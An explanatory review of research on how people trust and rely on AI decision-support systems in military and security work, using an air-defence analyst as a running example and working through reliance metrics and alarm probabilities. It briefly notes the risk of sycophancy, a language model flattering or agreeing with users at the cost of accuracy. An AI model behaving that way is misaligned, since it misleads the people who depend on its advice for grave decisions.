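# How people come to trust and rely on human-like AI in military and security decisions

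## What trust in a machine means, and where security work depends on it

Armed forces, intelligence services and police forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that people used to do, such as recognising objects in images, ranking targets and drafting assessments. Much of this software consists of decision-support systems, which give a person an identification, a ranking, an assessment or a recommended action and leave the decision to that person. How well this works depends on both the software and how the person judges its output. Psychologists and human factors researchers (who study how people work with equipment) have examined that judgement for several decades, mostly under the name of trust.

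An analyst at an air-defence post might see a track appear on her screen and, a moment later, see the software label it a hostile military aircraft. She can see its speed, height and heading, but not the aircraft itself, and she has perhaps twenty seconds to confirm or reject the label. If she confirms a wrong label, a missile crew may fire on an airliner, and if she rejects a correct one, the people she is guarding may die. She doesn't know how the software produced the label and has no time to find out, so her decision will depend largely on what she already thought of the software.

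Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify a hypothetical target, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them reconsider. Psychologists call this an advice-taking experiment. The change between a person's two answers measures how much the advice influenced them.

### The work these systems take over

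A system is human-like if it performs a task a person once did, even if it has no face or voice. Some systems also talk, look like people, or have a human name and manner.

The tasks fall roughly into five kinds: perceiving, judging, advising, planning and conversing. Kahn and colleagues describe military examples of most of them. In perceiving, the US military's Maven Smart System searches for targets with computer vision, which recognises objects in images. In judging, the Israeli system Lavender searches large databases of suspected combatants and recommends whom to target. In advising, Ukrainian systems such as Delta and Kropyva pool battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations to the units that consult them. In planning, software generates courses of action, which are alternative ways to move forces or distribute supplies. In conversing, an intelligence officer can ask a chatbot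 about a stack of reports in ordinary sentences and get answers in the same form. Most military decision-support systems are still in research and development, but several of these have already been used in war.

Tasks differ in how fully people can check the results. Identifying an aircraft as an airliner is either right or wrong, but a plan has no single correct answer, and the officer who asks for a plan may not know what she wants until she sees the options. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while choosing, so that the way the options are presented helps shape it. Conversational systems add the risk of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

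### Two models of trust

Most later work starts from an account of trust developed in the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. Vulnerability distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, and that is why they don't trust him with it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a manager would punish any double-dealing, but the manager's protection leaves him hardly vulnerable.

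In this model, trust depends partly on how the truster perceives the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a good radar technician may be a poor negotiator. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. People also differ in their propensity to trust, which matters most before they have any evidence about the other party.

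Being willing to depend on someone carries no risk until one acts on it. Mayer and colleagues proposed that people act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. The outcome then changes their view of the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity, and so how much they trust that person next time. Mayer and colleagues left these propositions, which concerned two people, for others to test. Their definition of trust covers only a party that the trusting person perceives as acting with a will of its own, so a farmer who plants in the hope of rain takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Philosophers still disagree about whether target-recognition software is more like a colleague or more like the weather.

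*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that shaped the study of trust in machines, responded to practical problems. Pilots had trusted an autopilot until it crashed their Airbus, and operators in paper mills had refused to use automatic controllers that might have helped them. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the automation produce trust, trust produces an intention to rely on it, and the intention produces reliance, which is behaviour. Other factors can interfere at any step. An operator who trusts a system may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than doing the job by hand. Workload and self-confidence also matter, so a tired operator may rely on a system she has little trust in.

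For machines Lee and See replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose. The correspondence is close, though not perfect.

| Trust in a person (Mayer and colleagues) | Trust in automation (Lee and See) | What the air-defence analyst would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does | How often does it label aircraft correctly? |
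| Integrity | Process: how it works | Does it weigh speed, height and route in a way that makes sense for this airspace? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it | Did they build it for this job, or for a different one? |

The last row is hard to apply to software, which has no goodwill toward anyone. Lee and See answered that designers build automation for a purpose and that it embodies their intentions. They added that people may attribute motives to a machine as it becomes more sophisticated, especially once it speaks. This is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as intention, feeling or understanding to something that is not human.

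Lee and See also supplied terms for describing how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, and later researchers apply the word to reliance as well. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An analyst who trusts a mediocre system almost as much as an excellent one has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust is tied to particular parts of what the system does, or to particular times. The analyst may have good reason to trust the labels on large aircraft in open sky but little reason to trust the labels on small drones near the ground. If she trusts the whole system equally at all times, her level of trust will be wrong for some of what the system does.

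### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

In ordinary speech and much research, "trust" can mean a fact about the machine, an opinion about it, a willingness to depend on it or the act of depending on it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish these four meanings. Actual trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a system worth trusting. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of how able, honest and well-meaning the system is. Trust is the willingness to depend on the system when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would have consequences. Reliance, which they call trusting behaviour, is the act of following the system, using it or delegating to it, whatever the person says about trusting it.

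Actual trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, trust and reliance can diverge at every step, although people usually assume that each leads to the next. Suppose that a recognition system performed very well in desert trials and that a unit now takes it to a crowded coast. The system is less trustworthy there, but people still see it as equally trustworthy because the trial results still circulate. One sergeant has disliked the system from the start and would rather not depend on it. Her orders require her to use it, and under pressure she confirms whatever it shows, so she relies on it almost totally despite her low trust in it.

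That case is invented, but Everett and colleagues report a similar pattern. In a cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human advisers, but they revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Other studies have found people who say they trust a system but do not use it. The cross-cultural study shows why a survey of officers' attitudes to AI cannot replace a record of how they use it, and why heavy use of a system is poor evidence that its users trust it. The study concerned moral advice, not targeting, so it does not show how an officer would behave.

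Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, and conclude that engineers can make a system reliable but cannot build trust into it, because trust is an inference that people make, often quickly and from slight cues. The evidence is mixed on whether people trust a system more when they can interpret how it works. People can even perceive the same system's accuracy differently, though accuracy looks like a plain number.

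People judge a system's morality as well as its competence. Performance trust is trust that a system will do its task well. Moral trust is trust that it is honest and will not do wrong. Everett and colleagues stress that people can evaluate a machine as though it had morals even if it has none. The distinction matters especially for autonomous weapons. These could turn out to be more efficient than soldiers, yet people strongly distrust them and disapprove of their use in military strikes, largely because they see them as less moral. In a study of twenty AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. Better accuracy figures may therefore do little to win the trust of someone whose doubts are moral.

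Both kinds of trust also depend on the task. Mayer and colleagues insisted that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what they are trusted to do, and Everett and colleagues argue the same about machines. We can therefore learn very little about an analyst and an aircraft from a general finding that people trust or distrust "AI".

### The objection that machines allow only reliance

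Some philosophers think it is a confusion to talk of trusting machines. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that when one person trusts another to do something, she is confident that he will do it, believes he is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if he does not. An AI system can meet all these conditions. But trust between people has two further features. If he fails her, she may feel betrayed and not just disappointed. She also believes that he acts from the right sort of motive, either goodwill towards her (the affective account of trust) or a commitment to doing what he ought (the normative account). Ryan argues that AI satisfies neither account, because a machine has no feelings and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. AI easily satisfies a third, rational account, which treats trust as simply a prediction of what the other party will do, but Ryan replies that a prediction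 that ignores motives is only reliance.

On this view, the confusion also does harm because it credits machines with human capacities and draws attention away from the people who build and use them. The point has some force in military affairs. For example, if a missile brings down an airliner after software mislabels the plane, an inquiry cannot hold the software accountable.

The objection assumes that only agents can be trusted, but this premise excludes less than it seems to. In a 1996 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, the philosopher Karen Jones held that one can rely on machinery but trust only "agents, natural or artificial", and she counted firms and government bodies as agents. The analyst could then trust the air force that issued her software, or the company that wrote it, even if she could only rely on the software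 itself. Other philosophers drop the premise. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, argues that people really do trust inanimate things, such as a ladder to hold their weight. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust in which a person stops asking whether a thing will do its job, as a climber does with a rope. Nguyen's account is the most useful for security work because it describes the analyst one should worry about, who has stopped asking whether the labels are right.

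Everett and colleagues argue that even if the philosophers are correct about what trust is, it remains an open question whether people treat AI systems as social agents that can be trusted. The evidence suggests that they do. People apply social rules to computers, and in virtual reality they shift their moral judgements towards those of AI characters, much as they do with a group of humans. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". These findings don't refute Ryan, who grants that people can say they trust artefacts and calls the attitude misplaced trust. The philosophers are mostly asking what deserves trust, while Everett and colleagues are mostly asking what people do trust. The second question matters more for predicting decisions, because misplaced trust influences people as much as well-placed trust does.

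People also treat machines somewhat differently from how they treat one another. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another operator, which was in fact the same controller. Their decision to delegate followed their trust more closely when they thought the partner was a machine. When they thought it was a person, the decision also depended on how they believed that person saw them. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but remain solely responsible when they delegate to a machine.

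In *Trust in AI*, a paper on military command for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) settle for a working definition of trust that requires positive expectations of how a system will behave but no assumptions about its motives. They keep vulnerability, the element common to most definitions, because trust requires that something be at risk.

### Relying too much and too little

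Automation bias is relying on a system more than its quality warrants. It produces two kinds of error, which Kahn and colleagues define by what the automation did beforehand. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as the analyst would if she confirmed a hostile label on an airliner. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a real attacker crosses the screen without a label and nobody checks it. Omissions are probably harder to study after the fact because there is no faulty output to examine. Both errors usually involve some cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool. Offloading is often the reason for having the tool, but it becomes a bias when people reduce their own checking further than the system's accuracy and the task's importance justify.

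Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, means giving a system's output less weight than its quality warrants, or less than one would give the same output from a person. Someone who ignores a bad algorithm but listens to an equally bad colleague is averse by the second standard but not by the first, because the algorithm's output warranted little weight.

A person can be free of both automation bias and aversion. Suppose a system labels a hundred aircraft and gets ninety right. An analyst with automation bias accepts every label and so repeats all ten mistakes. An analyst with aversion rejects the ten wrong labels, but also rejects twenty-five correct ones. A third analyst rejects only the ten wrong labels, so she shows neither failing and her trust is well calibrated. According to Kahn and colleagues, strong automation bias rules out aversion, but the absence of bias does not produce aversion.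 An academy that teaches cadets to question software will therefore not necessarily turn out officers who ignore it.

Strong bias rules out aversion only in the sense of a person's overall leaning towards one system on one task. A fourth analyst, who cannot tell right labels from wrong ones and accepts four in five of each, will accept eight of the ten wrong labels and reject eighteen of the ninety right ones. Her average rate of agreement with the machine would not show that she makes both kinds of mistake in the same shift.

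### Why security work is a hard case

Doctors using diagnostic software and drivers using satellite navigation face all of these problems, but they are worse in security work, partly because the events that matter are rare. Suppose one aircraft track in a thousand is hostile, and the software correctly labels 99 per cent of hostile tracks and 99 per cent of harmless ones. Among a thousand tracks, it will almost certainly flag the one hostile aircraft, but it will also flag about ten harmless ones, so a hostile label is right only about one time in eleven. An analyst who confirms every hostile label after hearing that the software is "99 per cent accurate" is overtrusting it, even though it is an excellent system.

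She should learn this from experience, but only if she sees the outcomes. In Mayer and colleagues' model, people revise their trust in someone after seeing the results of trusting them. Here she may never learn what a track was once it leaves the screen, and a strike can destroy the evidence of who was at the target. The enemy also has good reason to find out what the software responds to and to disguise a launcher as a lorry. A good record against last year's targets may therefore be a poor guide to how the software will perform against an opponent who has studied it.

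Speed is a major reason armed forces want these systems. According to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite, US Central Command used Maven in the 2026 war against Iran to bring commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Staff presumably spent some of those hours checking the information.

At an air-defence post, both relying on a machine and overruling it can put lives at risk. If people weigh trust against perceived risk, grave danger could therefore make them rely on the machine less or more. When the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had, according to Kahn and colleagues, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification for a wrong one of their own.

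## How reliance is measured, and how much of it is warranted

Researchers have to observe many decisions to tell whether people generally rely on such systems too much or too little, because one crew's mistake is not enough evidence. They also need a standard for how much reliance the system deserved. That standard is hard to set because the right amount of reliance depends on how common real targets are and how harmful each kind of mistake is, as well as on the software.

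### Research designs

The easiest method is to ask people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of flattering chatbots, used a questionnaire on which people rate a system from 0 to 7. Six items cover moral trust (for example, "is truthful" and "has goodwill") and four cover performance trust (for example, "is dependable"). Good questionnaires detect real differences between systems. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a three-item scale whose scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and which predicted whether people intended to rely on it. But those intentions were also self-reported. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that many researchers write their own questions, which makes results hard to compare. Everett and colleagues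 add that scales often ask both whether people trust a system and whether they think it reliable, so a single score can mix trust with perceived trustworthiness.

A conjoint survey shows each respondent several invented systems whose features vary at random. One might be a police camera network that is right 85 per cent of the time, and the next a fully autonomous drone that is right 99 per cent of the time. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one changes people's opinions. The method suits research on public attitudes, but respondents never use the systems.

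Trust games measure trust by how much money people will risk on a partner. In the version that *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes, each participant received 100 points, convertible into cash, and chose how many to send to an AI system. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. Someone who sent all 100 points would end with 150 if the AI returned half of the 300, and with nothing if it kept them all. Everett and colleagues doubt that the game works as well for machines as for people, because an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does. The game also measures whether people expect a partner to treat them fairly, whereas an analyst using recognition software mainly wants to know whether it is accurate.

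Advice-taking experiments, in which people answer a question before and after they see advice, come closer to the analyst's problem. When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is the distance between a person's first and final answers divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. If someone first puts a launcher 40 kilometres away, the software estimates 60 and she settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. The researchers know the true answer, so they can also check whether she was right to move. But the procedure makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, while the analyst at the air-defence post sees the label before she has formed a view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty used this two-step procedure,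 and twenty used lay people or online workers as participants.

Researchers can use simulators to measure reliance while people are busy. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US military aviators performed several flight tasks at once, with automation that was reliable either 70 or 90 per cent of the time. The researchers recorded how long the aviators left the automation on, how often they switched it on unprompted, and how often they did so after a prompt. Switching it on unprompted is a different kind of reliance from doing so after a prompt, and a questionnaire would probably miss the difference. Such studies are small because trained aviators are scarce.

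Wargames put officers or officials in an invented crisis, usually in teams, and let each decision affect the next. Researchers can watch a group argue over a machine's recommendation and then deal with the consequences. But games are expensive, and they are hard to compare because each one unfolds differently. There is also seldom a correct answer to score against, so researchers can tell that advice changed a decision but rarely whether the change was a mistake.

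### Supporting systems one does not trust

In *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) define the paradox as people's willingness to support or use AI that they do not trust. In October 2022 they ran a conjoint survey of 1,008 American adults. Each scenario combined one of five uses of AI (armed drones, police surveillance, surgery, driverless cars or social media moderation) with a degree of autonomy, a level of accuracy and a regulator. Respondents rated their support for the use of AI in that setting, and their trust in it, on a five-point scale.

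Support exceeded trust for all five uses. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap was widest for police surveillance, at 0.059, followed by armed drones, at 0.054. These gaps are statistically significant but small, since 0.054 is about a fifth of one step on the original scale. The gap was about as wide, at 0.052, in scenarios where humans kept full control of the machine. Part of the gap may therefore have little to do with AI, because people may find it easier to say they support something than to say they trust it.

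Kreps and colleagues proposed several reasons why people might support AI they distrust, and tested them in a second experiment. Four factors helped to account for people's support: fear of missing out, a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks, a belief that AI does the job efficiently, and an expectation that safeguards will improve. Transparency did not help to account for it. Fear of missing out might lead an officer to back a system she doubts because she expects the enemy to field one. But the four factors influenced trust almost as much as support, so they do not explain why support was higher than trust. Kreps and colleagues note that the second experiment did not study the paradox directly.

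The trust paradox is a gap between two opinions, but experiments that record behaviour have also found gaps between opinion and action. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. This may be because human and AI advisers suggested similar sums, about £36 on average when they named one.

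Trust scores do predict behaviour in some studies. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how far people said they relied on an AI system correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed earlier studies of automation and found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low. They also found that making automation more reliable raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as it raised their use of it. In the simulator study, trust scores did not predict how the aviators used the automation, but with only 17 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

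Trust and reliance diverge partly because they have different causes. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because it was available and asking it had no social consequences. One said that AI was the only option when they were stuck at two in the morning. An analyst with twenty seconds to decide and no colleague to ask is in much the same position.

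### Counting changes of mind

How often people follow a system's advice does not show how often they should have, so researchers have traditionally counted how much of the correct advice people follow and how much of the wrong advice they reject. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this. But people can agree with advice without relying on it. If an analyst would have called an aircraft hostile anyway, the software's hostile label has not changed her answer.

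Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice and one of the two was correct. They calculate two shares:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

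A perfect user would score 100 per cent on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues tested them with 200 people online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI system's verdict. The system was normally right 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on half. People who saw only the verdict switched to correct advice in 29.6 per cent of cases and resisted wrong advice in 71.9 per cent.

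People seem to have been reluctant to change their minds, whether the advice was right or wrong. They switched 28.1 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong, almost as often as when it was right. Schemmer and colleagues took the other 71.9 per cent, when people held out against wrong advice, as a sign that they were good at recognising it, but the similar switching rates suggest otherwise. People's accuracy fell slightly, from 55.5 per cent before the advice to 53.9 per cent after it.

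Adding the two shares gives a quick test of whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who never switches scores 0 and 100, someone who always switches scores 100 and 0, and someone who tosses a coin scores about 50 on each. All three total 100 without judging the advice. The hotel-review participants totalled 101.5. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the system's verdict, scored 38.9 and 69.5. Their total of 108.4 means they were slightly better than chance at choosing when to switch.

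A combined score for appropriate reliance can improve even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied appropriately on AI advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) as without them (40 per cent). The explanations seem to have made people slightly more willing to follow advice, right or wrong, which raises the score whenever most of the advice is right.

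The two shares leave out cases in which the person and the system make the same mistake, because then nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system. If an enemy disguised a launcher well enough to fool both the analyst and her software, neither share would change.

### How much to rely, and in which cases

Suppose that an analyst follows her software too often. Telling her to trust it less will help only if she then rejects the right labels. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate what people lose by following a system too much or too little from what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. They define a person's reliance level, γ, as the probability that she chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own:

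γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ her own)

They compare this with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it as well as possible. A person over-relies if her γ is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is lower. On this definition, accepting one wrong recommendation is not in itself over-reliance, since even the ideal decision-maker will sometimes accept one.

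In a hypothetical example of this calculation, an analyst and her software disagree about 100 contacts. Each contact is either hostile or harmless, so either the analyst or the software is right each time.

| Type of contact | Software right | Analyst right | Times she follows the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 large aircraft | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| 50 small drones | 15 | 35 | 20 |

If she always followed the software, she would be right 60 times, and if she never did, 40 times. Guo and colleagues call the higher score, 60, the rational baseline. If the type of contact is the only useful clue, the best policy is to follow the software on aircraft and ignore it on drones. This gives 45 + 35 = 80 correct answers, which is the rational benchmark. The difference of 20 is the most she can gain by combining the software's judgement with her own.

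She follows the software 60 times when the ideal is 50, so she over-relies. The best use of 60 acceptances, on all the aircraft and ten of the drones, would give an expected 76 correct answers. That is four fewer than the ideal 80, and this reliance loss is 20 per cent of the possible gain. In fact she accepts 40 labels on aircraft and 20 on drones, which gives an expected 64 correct answers if she picks them at random within each type. The drop from 76 to 64 is her discrimination loss, which is 60 per cent of the possible gain. A commander who told her only to follow the software less often would be addressing the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

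Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in data from an earlier experiment, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the system too much. People did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the shortfall in their performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that always following it would have produced better results than any group achieved, so human judgement could add almost nothing.

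These estimates depend on the best performance anyone could have achieved. Guo and colleagues calculated that ideal from the experiment's own data, which tends to overstate it because a pattern that fits past cases perfectly will not fit new ones as well. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

They also re-examined an experiment in which people predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. People did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no, and no fixed rule connected the two kinds of answer. So even someone with a good sense of the odds may turn them into decisions inconsistently.

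### What an alarm is worth

A radar post tracks 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are hostile. Its software flags 90 per cent of the hostile contacts and 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The software classifies 18 + 931 = 949 contacts correctly, or 94.9 per cent. But 49 of its 67 alarms are false, because attackers are rare. The probability that a flagged contact is hostile, p, is 18/67, or about 27 per cent.

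Whether to act on an alarm depends on what each mistake would cost. Let M be the cost of missing a hostile contact and W the cost of attacking a harmless one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the crew hold their fire after an alarm, they will be wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M. If they attack, they will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Attacking is therefore the better choice only when

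p × M > (1 − p) × W

or, after rearranging, when M/W is greater than (1 − p)/p. Here that ratio is 49/18, so a miss must cost more than about 2.7 times as much as a wrong attack.

A single missile could kill hundreds of sailors on a warship. If the harmless contacts in the area are mostly birds and stray drones, missing a real threat does far more than 2.7 times as much harm as wasting a shot, so the crew should act on the software's alarm even though it is probably false. If the harmless contacts are airliners, a wrong attack may kill as many people as a miss, and the same alarm is not a good enough reason to fire.

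The same rule applies to contacts the software does not flag. Only 2 of these 933 contacts are hostile, so attacking one would make sense only if a miss were more than about 466 times as bad as a wrong attack. If a miss is between 2.7 and 466 times as bad, a crew with no other information should follow the software every time, even though nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false. If a miss is less than 2.7 times as bad, the crew should ignore every alarm, even though the software is right about 19 contacts in 20. General advice to trust or distrust the software would therefore be wrong in one of these situations.

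Whether to act on an alarm also depends on how many attackers there are. Suppose war breaks out and 200 of the 1,000 contacts are hostile. The software now flags 180 of them, along with 40 harmless ones, so an alarm is right 82 per cent of the time. Acting on it makes sense even if a miss is only a quarter as bad as a wrong attack. The software has not changed, and its overall accuracy has fallen slightly, to 94 per cent. A crew that learned in peacetime to ignore its alarms would be wrong to keep ignoring them in the war.

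Overall accuracy misleads users because it counts every mistake equally and most contacts are harmless. Software that never raised an alarm would classify about 98 per cent of the original 1,000 contacts correctly but miss every attacker. Designers can increase accuracy by making the software less ready to raise an alarm. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how researchers use signal detection theory to judge warning systems by their misses and false alarms. The theory separates how well a system tells two things apart from how readily it raises an alarm. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a stricter setting of the radar software that flagged only 1 per cent of harmless contacts would flag about 73 per cent of hostile ones. Its accuracy would rise from 94.9 to about 98.5 per cent, but it would miss five or six attackers instead of two.

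The crew can often make a better decision by looking for more evidence before choosing whether to fire. Before the alarm, the odds that a contact was hostile were 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The software flags 90 per cent of hostile contacts and 5 per cent of harmless ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 49. Suppose a second sensor gives a warning for 80 per cent of hostile contacts and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If it warns too, the odds are multiplied by eight, to 144 to 49, which is a probability of about 75 per cent that the contact is hostile. This calculation is valid only if the software and the second sensor make their mistakes independently. If the same decoy fools both, the second warning raises the odds by much less than a factor of eight.

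Even researchers can fail to distinguish these quantities. Kreps and colleagues told their respondents that a model with 10 per cent false positives was, "in other words", correct 90 per cent of the time. The two descriptions seem to match if false positives means the share of harmless contacts that a system flags, since the radar software's rate is 5 per cent and its accuracy is close to 95 per cent. But a respondent could just as easily understand that nine alarms in ten are right, and for the radar software the true figure is about one in four.

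## How trust grows, breaks and recovers with experience

An analyst deciding how far to rely on her software usually knows little about how often it is right, or on which contacts. She starts with what she believes about machines in general and what she has heard about this software, and revises her view as she sees it succeed and fail.

Many researchers describe this process using Hoff and Bashir's model, which divides trust in automation into three layers. As *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* summarises them, dispositional trust is a person's overall tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the surroundings and the person's state at the time, and learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Some learned trust exists before a person first uses the system, and the rest develops during use.

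### Before first use

People's disposition to trust AI varies a good deal between countries. Everett and colleagues cite a review in which average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 47 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. They warn that such gaps may partly reflect who answered the surveys and how people in each country use rating scales. In England, people who trusted others more also tended to trust automation more, with a correlation of about 0.45.

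In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) report a seemingly opposite result, that students who trusted people less chose an AI chatbot more often. They gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented, and asked them to choose a guide from an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. But a student who distrusts adults, peers and priests has only the chatbot and the voice assistant left, so she may pick the chatbot without trusting it much. An officer with a low opinion of his intelligence staff might likewise turn to software he doesn't trust much.

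Situational trust helps explain why an analyst may treat the same software differently on different days. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists the user's self-confidence, the weather and the system's current behaviour among the influences on it, and *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* adds mood and fatigue. According to Everett and colleagues, people are more likely to trust AI when a demanding task leaves them less spare attention. If that holds at an air-defence post, trust will rise during a raid, when the crew have the least time to check the AI's output.

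A system's reputation also shapes trust before first use, and people's expectations can be far too high. In one experiment in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people and a statistical model ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. People who had not yet seen any results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, when people actually got about 2.

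The first few outcomes people see from an AI can have a lasting effect on how much they rely on it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people judged whether kitchens were following a set of rules. Those who saw a correct AI suggestion first relied on the AI more, and showed more automation bias, than those who saw a wrong one first. A sales demonstration that uses hand-picked examples might therefore leave officers trusting a product too much for some time afterwards.

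### A model of learning from outcomes

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a mathematical model around three findings from earlier experiments. A person's trust now depends on her trust a moment ago, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it settles down as she gains experience of the same machine. The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, which is a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, determine its shape, and its mean is the predicted level of trust:

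trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed weight to b. The weights differ from person to person, but for most people a failure has a larger weight than a success.

Suppose an analyst starts with a = 4 and b = 1, a success has a weight of 1, and a failure has a weight of 5.

| Stage | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
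| After ten successes | 14 | 1 | 0.93 |
| After one failure | 14 | 6 | 0.70 |
| After ten more successes | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |
| After a further sixty successes | 84 | 6 | 0.93 |

One failure more than cancels the effect of ten successes, and the analyst needs seventy more successes to regain her earlier level of trust. The failure's heavier weight is only part of the reason. Even if both had a weight of 1, a failure would lower her trust by about 0.06 while another success would raise it by only 0.004, because trust of 0.93 has much more room to fall than to rise.

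The starting values also determine how firmly a person holds her opinion. An analyst who starts with a = 40 and b = 10 has the same initial trust, 0.80, as one who starts with a = 4 and b = 1. If the software fails on first contact, the first analyst's trust falls only to 0.73, but the second's falls to 0.40. A survey of their trust before first use would not distinguish between them.

If the software is right with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

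r × (success weight) / [r × (success weight) + (1 − r) × (failure weight)]

With equal weights this equals r, so an analyst using software that is right 90 per cent of the time would settle at 0.90. With weights of 1 and 5 she would settle at 0.64. That underestimates how often the software is right, but it may be a reasonable guide to action because a failure can do far more harm than a success does good.

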